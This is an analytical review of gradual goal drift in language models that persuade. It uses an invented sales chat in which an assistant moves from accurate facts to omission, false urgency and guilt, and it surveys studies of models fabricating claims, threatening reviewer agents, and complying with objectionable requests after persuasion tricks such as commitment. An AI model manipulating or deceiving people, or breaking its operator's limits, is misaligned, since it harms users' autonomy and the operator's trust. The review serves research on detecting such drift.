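# Gradual goal drift in long persuasive conversations and how to detect it

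## What it means for a model to drift while persuading

Goal drift in persuasive conversations is a gradual change in how a language model tries to change someone's mind. A company or a researcher gives the model a task, such as selling a subscription or arguing for a policy. Over several messages, the model may begin to mislead, press harder than its instructions allow, defend a view it did not start with, or drop the task. Each message differs only a little from the one before, so a reader who checks messages one at a time can miss the change.

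### How a persuader works

The *persuader* is the model tasked with changing someone's belief or behaviour. The *target* is the real or simulated person it addresses. A *turn* is one message and the reply to it, and the *trajectory* is the whole sequence of turns.

A persuader model starts from a system prompt, which the operator writes and the target normally never sees. The prompt sets the model's role and goal, and it may also set limits, such as a ban on false claims. To generate each reply, the model processes the system prompt and every message so far, including its own. The model doesn't change between turns, but the text it processes grows. By the sixth reply, that text includes five of the persuader's earlier messages, and the system prompt makes up a smaller share of it. Apart from chance in the choice of words, drift within a conversation must come from this growing history.

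Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, built a typical simulation. Their persuader receives a role, a goal and a set of true facts that the target, a second model, cannot see, for instance that an investment's advertised returns are inflated. A scorer who knows these facts can later tell exaggeration from accurate description. The conversation runs for up to 15 turns and does not end if the target refuses, so the persuader can keep repeating its request. The persuader also receives a list of strategies it may use, so any bad tactics partly reflect the options it was given.

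*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used different versions of a system prompt in experiments with human targets. One version directs the model to use particular manipulative techniques. Another gives it a covert goal, names no such techniques, and tells it not to invent misinformation or deceive. The second version is more relevant to drift because the model has to arrive at manipulative tactics without being told to use them.

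### A sales conversation in six turns

In an invented example, an online shop sells washing machines, and its chat assistant has one goal, to sell a three-year service plan for 120 dollars. The assistant must describe the plan accurately and accept a clear refusal. A customer, Dana, has just bought a machine. The manufacturer's guarantee already covers the first two years, and the price of the plan never changes. Both facts are in the assistant's system prompt.

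| Turn | What the assistant writes | Tactic | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The price of the plan, its length and the repairs it covers | Facts | 0.1 |
| 2 | An accurate range for repair bills, in answer to Dana's question | Facts | 0.1 |
| 3 | Details of the two most expensive repairs, with no word of the cheap and common ones | Selective facts | 0.2 |
| 4 | The likely bill if the machine fails next year, with no mention of the guarantee | Selective facts | 0.3 |
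| 5 | A warning that the offer ends tonight | False urgency | 0.4 |
| 6 | A remark that a careful parent would not risk leaving the children without clean clothes | Guilt | 0.5 |

On this scale 0 means no sign of manipulation and 1 means an unmistakable case. A filter that blocks single messages above, say, 0.7 lets all six through. Neighbouring scores never differ by more than 0.1. A human reader who saw only the fifth message would probably shrug as well, because shops do run offers that end tonight, and nothing in the message shows that this one doesn't. Yet the last score is five times the first. (How to combine turn scores, and when they should set off an alarm, are separate problems that come later.)

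Simulations give some support for the order of the tactics. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 models advised a simulated user for four turns while pursuing a hidden goal, in 13,000 conversations overall. Blurred definitions and flattering agreement with the user's mistakes were concentrated in the early turns, fabricated facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail and attempts to foster dependence mostly towards the end. This pattern is an average, so it doesn't establish that any single conversation passes through all the stages. The models also had a description of the user's weaknesses from the start.

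### Changes in tactics, stance and goal

A *tactic* is a way of trying to persuade someone, such as evidence, false urgency or guilt. In Dana's conversation, the assistant is selling the same plan at turn six as at turn one, but its tactics have become worse.

*Stance* is the position a model states or defends on a question. The shop can't tell from Dana's transcript whether the model's stance has moved, because its sales role requires it to praise the plan. To find out, the shop would have to ask the model outside that role, before and after the conversation, whether the plan is good value for someone with a two-year guarantee. If the answer changed from "no" to "yes" without any new information about the plan, the stance has moved. This could happen even in a polite conversation without manipulation.

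An assistant can also drift by changing its goal. Suppose Dana complains about a late delivery, and the assistant apologises, chats about couriers and never returns to the service plan. Its manipulation scores would fall to zero, and a monitor that measured only manipulation would record an improvement. Dana may well be better off, but the assistant has stopped doing the job the shop gave it.

*Goal drift* occurs when a model moves away, over a conversation or task, from the goal set at the start or from the limits on pursuing it. In Dana's case, the sales target never changed, but the shop's prompt required accuracy. The misleading answer at turn four and the invented deadline at turn five broke that limit, so they count as goal drift. If the prompt had set no such limit, the same messages would show only a change in tactics.

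Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift numerically in *Technical Report*. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal in the system prompt, such as cutting the emissions of the companies it holds. Staff messages and news articles then pushed the models toward a competing goal, such as profit, but never told them to switch. Let *b* be the share of the available budget that a model invests in line with its goal in a baseline run without this pressure, and *e* the share under pressure. The drift score is *b* − *e*, or zero if *e* is larger. A model that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

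The second score covers drift through inaction, in runs where the model had to follow a temporary goal and then return to the original one. It measures how much more of the portfolio stayed in the leftover holdings than in the baseline run. The assistant that never gets back to the service plan has drifted in much the same way, though it wrote nothing objectionable.

The baseline distinguishes drift from manipulation. An assistant that uses guilt from the first turn is manipulative, but if it continues at the same level, it has not drifted. Arike and colleagues also judge only behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the model. In this sense, a goal is whatever the instructions set, and drift is departure from it.

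### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence that aims to change a belief or behaviour. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their goals and offers facts and reasons that the target can examine. Manipulation bypasses or impairs the target's reasoning, often covertly. Deception is a type of manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. They exclude coercion from persuasion because it forcibly restricts the target's options.

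Philosophers have long disagreed about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts the main theories into a few families, most of which have trouble explaining Dana's conversation. One influential view holds that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits the missing guarantee at turn four but not the guilt trip at turn six, since people usually notice a guilt trip and Dana knows exactly what the assistant wants. A second family treats manipulation as trickery, which can include undeserved guilt but has difficulty with plain nagging. Theories that treat manipulation as pressure explain nagging well but say little about a quiet omission. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers all these cases but leaves open what they have in common.

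Instead of defining manipulation strictly, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of a cluster of features it has, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and lacking transparency, with no clear boundary. If that is right, a graded score suits the concept better than a yes or no, and rewording the definition will not eliminate the borderline cases.

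Selective facts are the hardest part of the example, because every seller selects and everything the assistant writes at turn three is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that accurate information may still manipulate through the choice of what to present, and it notes that one-sided accounts probably work best on a target who expects objective advice. Whether the selection manipulates Dana therefore depends largely on what Dana takes the assistant to be. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) makes this a main axis of its taxonomy, contrasting open advocacy, which the recipient can weigh as advocacy, with pursuit of an undisclosed aim that the user has no reason to suspect. An assistant that introduces itself as a salesperson is closer to open advocacy. If it had the same system prompt but were labeled an "independent adviser", it would be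 hiding its aim from the first message, before any drift.

Even tactics with plain names can have unclear boundaries. Liu and colleagues define false scarcity as creating a *false* sense of urgency or scarcity. Akbulut and colleagues use a definition of false urgency that covers pressing someone by stressing a limited timeframe. Read literally, it would also include a shop that truthfully tells customers its sale ends tonight.

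Dana might read all six messages and buy nothing. Akbulut and colleagues would still call the attempt to manipulate a process harm, because it fails to respect the target's ability to decide. They use "outcome harm" for damage that follows when an attempt succeeds. Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act focuses on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Drift in tactics concerns process, and a transcript can show it whether or not the target gives in.

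### What a model judge measures

Few research groups can pay people to read thousands of conversations, so most use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's messages. The judge is given definitions of the tactics, a scale and a transcript, and returns scores, usually with reasons or quotations. Liu and colleagues also give their judge the true facts of the case. It rates 15 tactics as 0 (absent), 1 (ambiguous) or 2 (clearly present). Yue and colleagues use 15 strategies and a scale from 0 to 10, and they give their judge the private reasoning that the persuader writes before each reply. An outside observer of a deployed chatbot may not have access to that reasoning.

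One of these judges is instructed to avoid missing any unethical tactic, and the other not to give a zero lightly. Both instructions push scores upwards, so comparing score levels across papers means little.

Liu and colleagues report that human checkers confirmed 92.6% of the judge's assessments, and that most disagreements were about whether the use of a tactic was mild or clear. But the checkers were reviewing scores the judge had already given, which makes agreement more likely. In Yue and colleagues' study, people scored conversations from scratch, and their scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, even after a correction for each person's scoring habits. At that level, the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. Yue and colleagues interpret the result as support for the judge, which seems generous.

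Akbulut and colleagues found that their judge matched expert labels 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of messages that an earlier judge had flagged. Experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. So for borderline messages, such as Dana's turns three to six, there is hardly a settled human answer to check the judge against.

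Raters also disagree about labels other than manipulation. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge labeled what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed with it. Agreement was 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans, on a scale that also corrects for chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated every turn. All five agreed on about a quarter of the turns, and the model judge did worse where they disagreed more.

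In the sales example, any single step is weak evidence of drift. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.14. That is larger than the 0.1 step between neighbouring turns, but the rise of 0.4 from first to last is nearly three times that error. A trajectory can therefore show drift that its separate messages do not, provided the errors are independent. But a judge that has just read five increasingly pushy messages may score the sixth more harshly because of them, so the errors may not be independent.

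A high score also does not mean that a person's belief moved much. Shen and colleagues ran detection prompts from four earlier projects on conversations with 1,035 people and compared the results with how far each person's belief had moved. The correlations were all close to zero except the one for a general rating of persuasiveness, which was only 0.137.

### Kinds of evidence

Simulated persuasion, with one model talking to another, can show which tactics a persuader turns to after it accepts a task, but it is poor at showing why. To find out why, researchers vary what a model has already agreed to and test whether agreeing to a small request makes it more likely to agree to a larger one. Stance experiments test whether arguing a case shifts the model's own position, and long simulations test whether drift keeps growing or levels off. Measurements inside a model can test whether a change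 is detectable in its internal activity as well as in its words. Only studies with people can establish how any of this affects human beliefs and choices. Finding out whether it happens outside the laboratory requires records of deployed sales agents. Detection tests measure whether a system that reads Dana's whole conversation would catch what a check on each message misses, and how many harmless conversations it would flag.

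## Simulated persuasion: what models do after accepting the task

### Refusing a task and carrying it out

A refusal test ends once the model accepts the task. It would be of little use to Dana's shop, because selling service plans is a legitimate job that the assistant should accept, and the problems begin after it does.

Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to measure both stages. Their benchmark, PersuSafety, released in April 2025, contains 472 tasks with harmful aims, from financial scams to misinformation, and 100 neutral ones. An OpenAI model wrote the tasks, and human reviewers removed the implausible ones. GPT-4o played the target, and eight models played the persuader, including GPT-4o itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. All eight are now obsolete, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact scores.

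Human checkers first recorded which tasks each model refused. A refusal counted only if the model named the ethical problem, declined, and kept declining when the user persisted. The judge then scored 15 unethical tactics in the conversations that took place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but scored high on unethical tactics in the tasks it accepted. Mistral-7B, a small open model, accepted most of the harmful tasks. For most models, the most common tactics were false information and manipulative appeals to emotion.

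Liu and colleagues conclude that a model's refusals don't predict how ethically it behaves in the tasks it accepts. That seems right, but it doesn't show that cautious models behave worse once they start. Each model's tactic scores cover only the tasks it accepted, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cover a minority of the tasks, while Mistral-7B's cover most of them. A fairer comparison would use only the tasks that all eight models accepted. A model that follows prompts well will probably also use more of the tactics listed in the persuader's prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge, so it graded its own conversations.

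A newer study found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed one AI agent to influence another, in some runs by coercion. Where the second agent had to review the first one's work, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 26% of the coercion runs. It accepted the rest and then did very little coercing. Across all the settings, it expressed a threat in 17 of 2,221 runs. (In about a quarter of its review runs it did use a tool that could put pressure on the reviewer, almost always to log a code review as blocking a release, which Smith and colleagues consider ambiguous at most.)

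Whether a model accepts a task also depends on how the request is worded. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for direct help with 100 clearly harmful acts, and it refused every time. When they told it to talk a simulated user into the same acts, it tried in 59 cases. Developers can narrow this gap once they know about it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google heard of the results before publication, and that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to persuade on extreme topics. Preliminary tests of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found almost no attempts. But better refusals only help when a model is deciding whether to accept a task, so they don't address a legitimate sales conversation that turns bad at turn five.

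### Known weaknesses and outside pressure

PersuSafety's 100 neutral tasks are closer to Dana's case. Liu and colleagues ran them with the target's weaknesses hidden from the persuader, and again with those weaknesses described in its prompt. With the description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score on a scale from 0 to 2 rose from 0.70 to 1.28 for guilt-tripping and from 1.29 to 1.77 for manipulative emotional appeals. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the score for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07.

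The prompt that contains the description also includes an instruction for the persuader to choose its strategies with the target's weaknesses in mind. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the rise comes from knowing a weakness and how much comes from the instruction to use it.

Neither condition changes during a conversation, so this doesn't measure drift, but it does suggest one way drift could start. A deployed persuader may have no profile of the customer at turn one, but it builds one as the customer talks. If Dana mentions the children at turn four, the assistant can use them in a guilt trip at turn six, even though its system prompt never mentioned them.

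Pressure had a much smaller effect. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o deadlines, penalties or competing demands on the neutral tasks, its average score across tactics rose from 0.24 to 0.29. Promising the persuader a benefit raised it only to 0.25. More than half of the rise under pressure came from targets who avoid conflict, with whom the score rose from 0.22 to 0.32. With anxious targets it stayed at 0.24. The 0.05 rise is small on a scale that runs to 2, and the models ran at a setting that makes their wording vary, so a repeat might give a noticeably different figure.

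### The order in which tactics appear

PersuSafety's judge gives each tactic one score for the whole conversation, so the scores don't show the order in which a model used the tactics. Yue and colleagues looked for an order with CogManip, their June 2026 benchmark of four-turn conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios divide evenly among emotional support, rules with unclear limits, civic issues, purchases and life plans. In one, a price-conscious shopper asks an assistant with a hidden goal to help choose between a new smartwatch and last year's cheaper model.

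Yue and colleagues interpret the order they found as a progression. The model first reframes the question, partly by hinting that the user's own attitude is the real problem. It then shapes the facts while making insincere concessions, and finally applies emotional pressure.

The curves show when a tactic occurs, given that it occurs. Suppose a tactic appears in 20 conversations out of 1,000, and in 15 of those it appears in the last turn. Its curve would peak sharply at the end, even though the other 980 conversations never contained it. In CogManip, fabrication and emotional blackmail both average below 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, so the late peak for emotional blackmail doesn't mean a typical conversation ends with it.

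Some of the order in which tactics appear also comes from the scoring rules. One sign of fostered dependence is withholding a concrete solution for two or more turns in a row, which can't happen in a first message. For an insincere concession, the assistant usually has to soften its tone, build trust and then return to the hidden goal, which also takes time. The rules don't explain the timing of fabrication or emotional blackmail, since either could appear in any message.

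The persuader's prompt may contribute too. Before every reply, it makes the model write down the user's current state, whether the last strategy worked, and what to try next. A model that has to review its strategy after every turn will probably change strategy more often than one that simply answers. Rerunning CogManip without this step would be easy and would show whether the order persists.

Two other results from CogManip deserve some suspicion. Feigned neutrality and false claims to share the user's aims were among the highest-scoring tactics, but the prompt gives the model a hidden goal and forbids any mention of it, so the setup already requires a good deal of concealment. None of the 13,000 conversations contained flat denial of facts or stubborn defence of an error after the user had pointed it out. Yue and colleagues attribute this to safety training. They may be right, but a model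 can only defend an error in this way if the simulated user notices it, and four turns leave little time for that.

### How changes to the system prompt alter the tactics

An operator such as Dana's shop controls the system prompt, so it matters how much the prompt's wording can affect the model's behavior. Yue and colleagues collected 4,000 more conversations with altered prompts, using DeepSeek-V3.2, which had one of the four highest manipulation totals, and GPT-5.4, which scored lower. One version of the prompt told the model to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy. The other added demands, such as steering the user toward a particular option or making the user more dependent.

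DeepSeek-V3.2 responded strongly. Under the added demands, its score for creating dependence rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. With the protective wording, they fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Its fabrication score fell in both cases, by 0.47 under the added demands and by 0.60 with the protective wording. Yue and colleagues suggest that the added demands moved the model away from inventing facts and toward emotional control.

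The protective wording also raised a few scores, including the one for feigned neutrality. This could be an artefact, because a model told to be neutral will write neutral-sounding sentences, and a judge whose rules treat false neutrality as a tactic may then count them as that tactic.

GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either prompt. The simulated user kept about the same degree of independent judgment, and the most openly harmful tactics stayed at the same level. GPT-5.4's lower starting point might explain why the protective wording removed so little, but not why the added demands had so little effect. Yue and colleagues attribute this stability to the model's safety training, which is plausible, but a comparison of two models can't establish it.

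The paper also overstates its case by calling DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour under the original prompt spontaneous, since that prompt already contains a hidden goal and a list of the user's vulnerabilities. A more modest result matters for a shop. With some models, an instruction to respect the customer's autonomy reduces the emotional tactics that tend to come late in a conversation. The conversations lasted only four turns, so they can't show whether the instruction still works at turn forty.

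### Why attempts to persuade can become rarer

Kowal and colleagues found a change that seems to go in the opposite direction. In ten-turn conversations, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B often attempted to persuade at first, then did so less often. The test used their benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which covers 600 topics from harmless facts to serious crimes. The persuader is prompted to convince a simulated user of a claim, and the user's initial belief in it is at most 20 out of 100. A judge reads the conversation so far and decides whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade.

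Kowal and colleagues attribute the decline to natural conversational drift, in which the conversation wanders to side issues or the persuader starts flattering the user, so they limited their main tests to three turns. The shop assistant who chats about couriers and never returns to the service plan fails in the same way.

Another possible explanation is that some of the persuaders had succeeded. On harmless factual topics, the judge found 2,970 messages that attempted persuasion and 45 that didn't, of which none came at turn one, 8 at turn two and 37 at turn three. The simulated user may well accept a claim such as "light travels faster than sound" by the third turn, leaving nothing to argue about. Kowal and colleagues didn't track the user's belief in the experiments they report, so their results can't distinguish a persuader that lost its goal from one that reached it.

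Either way, the decline in attempts is compatible with the order of tactics in CogManip. Suppose that in 100 conversations the persuader makes 95 attempts at turn one, 5 of them with a guilt trip, and 50 attempts at turn ten, 15 of them with a guilt trip. Attempts have nearly halved, while the share with a guilt trip has risen from about 5% to 30%. APE would record the drop in attempts, and CogManip would record the shift toward guilt trips.

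The two designs also differ in ways that could affect how long a model keeps trying:

| | Yue and colleagues | Kowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 turns | 10 turns in this test, 3 in the main ones |
| Persuader's role | Adviser with a hidden goal | Advocate for a claim |
| Target | Asks for advice | Doubts the claim and knows that the AI wants to persuade |
| Before each reply | Persuader writes a private plan for reaching its goal | No planning step |
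| Judge's scale | 15 tactics, each from 0 to 10 | Attempt or no attempt |

The planning step may matter most. In CogManip, the model writes about its goal immediately before every reply, so the goal is always in recent text. In APE, the persuader's goal is stated only in the system prompt, which becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. If this explains the difference, a planning step would keep a persuader on task and might also make it persist in trying to persuade. Neither study tested this.

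Kowal and colleagues used a yes-or-no scale because their judge was less reliable on finer ones. With two options, the judge matched the majority human label for 84% of messages, or 0.66 after a correction for chance. They also told persuaders to argue at a set intensity and checked whether the judge could identify it. For GPT-4o's messages, the judge was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. On the hundred-level scale, it kept choosing certain values, such as 85. Exact matches are hard to achieve on a scale that long, and some errors may have occurred because the persuaders didn't argue at the requested intensity. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about small differences on CogManip's scale from 0 to 10.

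But a yes-or-no scale can't show a change in tactics. The assistant's messages to Dana would probably all count as attempts to persuade, from the accurate repair costs to the guilt trip.

### Manipulation in one task and another

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tests whether manipulation is a fixed trait of a model. If it were, a shop could simply use the model that ranked least manipulative on a benchmark. The study ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 13,590 scenarios. The first five tasks were bargaining, a debate before a jury, a game with a common pool of tokens, sales, and a committee that rates candidates. For each task, the paper ranks the models by how much they manipulated when the prompt permitted it.

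The correlation between two tasks' rankings is 1 when both tasks put the models in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. It averaged 0.055 over the ten pairs of tasks. For debate and sales it was −0.54, and the most manipulative model in the debates was the least manipulative one in sales.

Comparing only six models is noisy, because even unrelated rankings of six items typically have a correlation of around 0.45 in one direction or the other. An average near zero over ten pairs is evidence against a strong common ranking, but a weak one could still exist. The tasks also measure different things. The token game measures the share of tokens a model keeps for itself, while the debates measure whether the jury's belief moved. A model that keeps more tokens isn't necessarily a better debater, and a high score on either task doesn't necessarily make a model a manipulator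 in the sense that matters to Dana.

The sales task is the closest to Dana's case. A scripted buyer asks five fixed questions about a product, and a program, rather than a model judge, checks each answer against a record of the product's features and known defects. Zaman and colleagues varied the quality of the product, the stated reward for selling it, and whether the prompt banned or allowed manipulation. Product quality mattered most, with an average effect of 0.087 on their standardised measure, compared with 0.026 for the wording about manipulation and 0.010 for the reward. A service plan that overlaps with two years of free guarantee is hard to sell honestly, so this evidence suggests that the shop should review the plan as well as the prompt.

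Stated rewards also had little effect in three of the other tasks, where the prompt only repeated an aim the model already had. They had more effect in the bargaining game and the committee, where they changed what the model could win or lose. This may explain why pressure had a small effect in PersuSafety, since the deadlines and penalties there existed only as text.

### Whether deception and coercion pay

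In Zaman and colleagues' sales task, all six models obeyed an explicit ban on manipulation. Smith and colleagues found much less compliance with a ban on fabrication. In three of their five settings, one agent submits a proposal that breaks written rules, and a reviewer agent has to accept or reject it. The agents exchange up to eight messages, and the first agent can keep trying after a rejection. When the prompt asked for persuasion but forbade fabrication, 57% of runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when the agent had no instruction to influence the reviewer.

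These agents broke a limit set in their prompt, so this is the closest any of the simulations came to the invented deadline in Dana's conversation. However, the 57% is measured over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether the agents started honestly before making false claims. The difference from the sales task may come from how the other party behaves. A buyer who asks five factual questions and moves on gives the seller little reason to add anything, whereas a reviewer who keeps saying no gives the agent repeated chances to try something else.

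Smith and colleagues also ran a scheduling task, in which two agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the reviewer's approval rate and how the scheduling negotiations ended.

| Instruction | Gain in approvals by the reviewer's first reply | Gain by the eighth message | Got the preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
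|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 1.5 | 19.1 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 5.0 | 31.3 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 0.7 | 5.8 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Nearly all of the gain in approvals came after the reviewer's first reply. Persistence led to more approvals, at least with these reviewers, though part of the gain came from extra chances, because the comparison runs stopped at the reviewer's first decision.

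In the scheduling task, an agent scores 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for an unfavorable one or no meeting. An agent that always settled for the acceptable time would average 0.5. The shares in the table imply averages of at most 0.54 for coercion, 0.51 for persuasion and 0.78 for deception. Coercion often won the preferred time, but it caused nearly as many negotiations to fail. (The coercion runs had a limit of eight messages instead of 12, so the true share of failures may be lower.) The effect of coercion also depended heavily on the other party. It lowered the average score of every agent that faced Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tends to offer a compromise and then hold to it, but raised the average score in nine of the 12 pairings with the other two models.

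The models that made more threats didn't win more approvals from the reviewers either. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98% of its coercion runs and won approval in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat and also won approval in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and won approval in only 13% and 12%. The models differ in skill, so the comparison doesn't prove that threats reduce approvals. To test that, a researcher would have to continue the same conversation after a refusal, both with and without a threat.

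*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a game of conquest in which AI players negotiate with one another. Steering one player to deceive raised its rate of deception from 21.1% to 83.0% and its share of wins from 22.2% to 32.7%. Steering it to bargain harder raised its share of wins to 30.9%, so most of the gain was possible without steering it to deceive.

Training models on successful conversations like these would reinforce deception more than threats. But none of the other parties was human, and a reviewer model's tendency to accept claims it can't check is weak evidence of how Dana would react.

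### What the target contributes to the change

Liu and colleagues publish one conversation in full, and it shows a problem that recurs across the simulations. The persuader is selling a retirement plan with inflated projected returns. It begins with general enthusiasm, promises high returns in its second message, and by the seventh claims that clients have doubled or tripled their money within a few years. This looks like drift from exaggeration to fabrication.

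But the target led the persuader to the claim about doubled money by asking increasingly specific questions, first about how the strategy works, then about its risks, and then about how other clients have done. The claim answers a request for examples of success, and the persuader might have made it at turn two if the target had asked for examples then. We can't tell from the transcript, because the target's questions changed along with the turn number.

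The same is true of CogManip. Its simulated user opens with a dilemma, and an assistant can hardly avoid saying what the dilemma is about, so framing is likely to appear early. If the user still hesitates at turn four, emotional pressure is an obvious way to try to persuade them. The order of tactics could therefore reflect the usual course of an advice conversation, with little influence from the persuader's own earlier messages.

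A better design would stop the conversation at several points, ask the same question each time, and compare the answers. If the persuader answers honestly at turn two but invents success stories in response to the same question at turn eight, the conversation history caused the change. Researchers could then replace the persuader's earlier messages with milder ones, keep the target's messages fixed, and see whether the answer improves. This would test whether a model's own earlier messages influence its later behavior. Zaman and colleagues' sales task is a partial step toward this design because its scripted buyer asks every model the same questions, but the main score combines all five answers instead of comparing early ones with late ones.

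In some respects, the choice of model for the target has a limited effect on the results. Kowal and colleagues repeated their test of GPT-4o on clearly harmful topics with two simulated users and five judges. In every combination, most first messages counted as attempts (56% to 74%). That check covers only the first turn, when the target has had little chance to influence the conversation.

How the target gives way is a bigger concern. CogManip's simulated user is instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant hits a weakness. One judge then rates both the assistant's manipulation and the user's resistance in a single pass. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between the two ratings and take it as evidence that stronger manipulation has more effect. But a strong correlation is close to guaranteed when the user is told to waver and the same judge gives both ratings.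 It can't be used to predict how often real customers would give in, especially as simulated customers misrepresent real ones in other ways too.

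## Commitment experiments: does a first yes lead to a larger one?

A *commitment effect* makes someone more willing to do or say something because of what they have already agreed to, done or said. If language models show this effect, a persuader's early messages could increase the harm done by later ones. Psychologists have studied the effect in people since the 1960s, and the experiments on models borrow heavily from their work.

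### The original experiments with people

In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned housewives and asked if a group of men could come to their homes and list all their household products. About 22% of the women who heard only this request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier.

Freedman and Fraser added two groups to test whether the second group had agreed more often simply because they felt they knew the caller. Women in one agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them, and about 33% later agreed to the visit. Women in the other only heard about the organisation, and about 28% later agreed. Neither figure was significantly higher than the original 22%, so familiarity explained little of the rise.

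In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to put a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Of those who had received no earlier request, 4 out of 24 (17%) agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked another group to display a small sign about safe driving, and 19 out of 25 (76%) of that group accepted the billboard. Even when the first request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, about 47% accepted the billboard.

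Freedman and Fraser called the technique *foot-in-the-door*: making a small request first so that a larger, related one is more likely to succeed.

### Explanations and the size of the effect

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Daryl Bem developed this idea into self-perception theory, which holds that we partly infer our attitudes from our own behaviour. If the theory is right, paying people for the first favour should weaken the effect, because the money explains why they did it. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) found that people who were paid a dollar to sign a petition on homelessness rated themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did, and fewer of them agreed to help with a food drive two days later.

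Another explanation is that people dislike contradicting what they did before, whether or not their self-image has changed. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1995 with a questionnaire on how much people value consistency. Among those who valued it highly, 33 out of 50 agreed to a long survey after a short one, compared with 27 out of 54 who got only the long request. Among the rest, the short survey made no difference. This fits the explanation, but the groups were small enough that chance could have produced much of the gap.

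Self-perception theory also has trouble explaining which individuals comply. Donald Gorassini and James Olson measured self-image and compliance in the same people in 1995. A first favour raised both on average, but the people who came to see themselves as more altruistic weren't the ones who became more likely to agree.

The average effect is much smaller than the billboard experiment suggests. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement. In two equal groups, that means about 58.5% agreeing with the technique and 41.5% without it. The billboard result is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.59. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine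 but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

The timing of the second request also matters. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied whether the second request came immediately or two days later, and whether the same person made it. The technique worked in every combination except when the same person asked again immediately, as happens in a chatbot conversation. Other experimenters have obtained the effect within a single encounter, so the exception isn't a firm rule, but the human evidence gives little reason to expect a large effect in a chat.

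### A first yes from a language model

The effect in models is nevertheless large. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The study tested seven of Cialdini's principles of persuasion on two requests that the model usually refuses. Across all seven, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. For one of the requests, compliance rose from 19% to 100% when the model had first agreed to a milder version.

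In May 2026, a larger study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every combination of the three models, six target requests, seven principles and two prompt versions 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A model judge rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

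| Principle | Control | With the principle | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (an easier related request first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (what others do) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority (an expert's standing) | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (limited time) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
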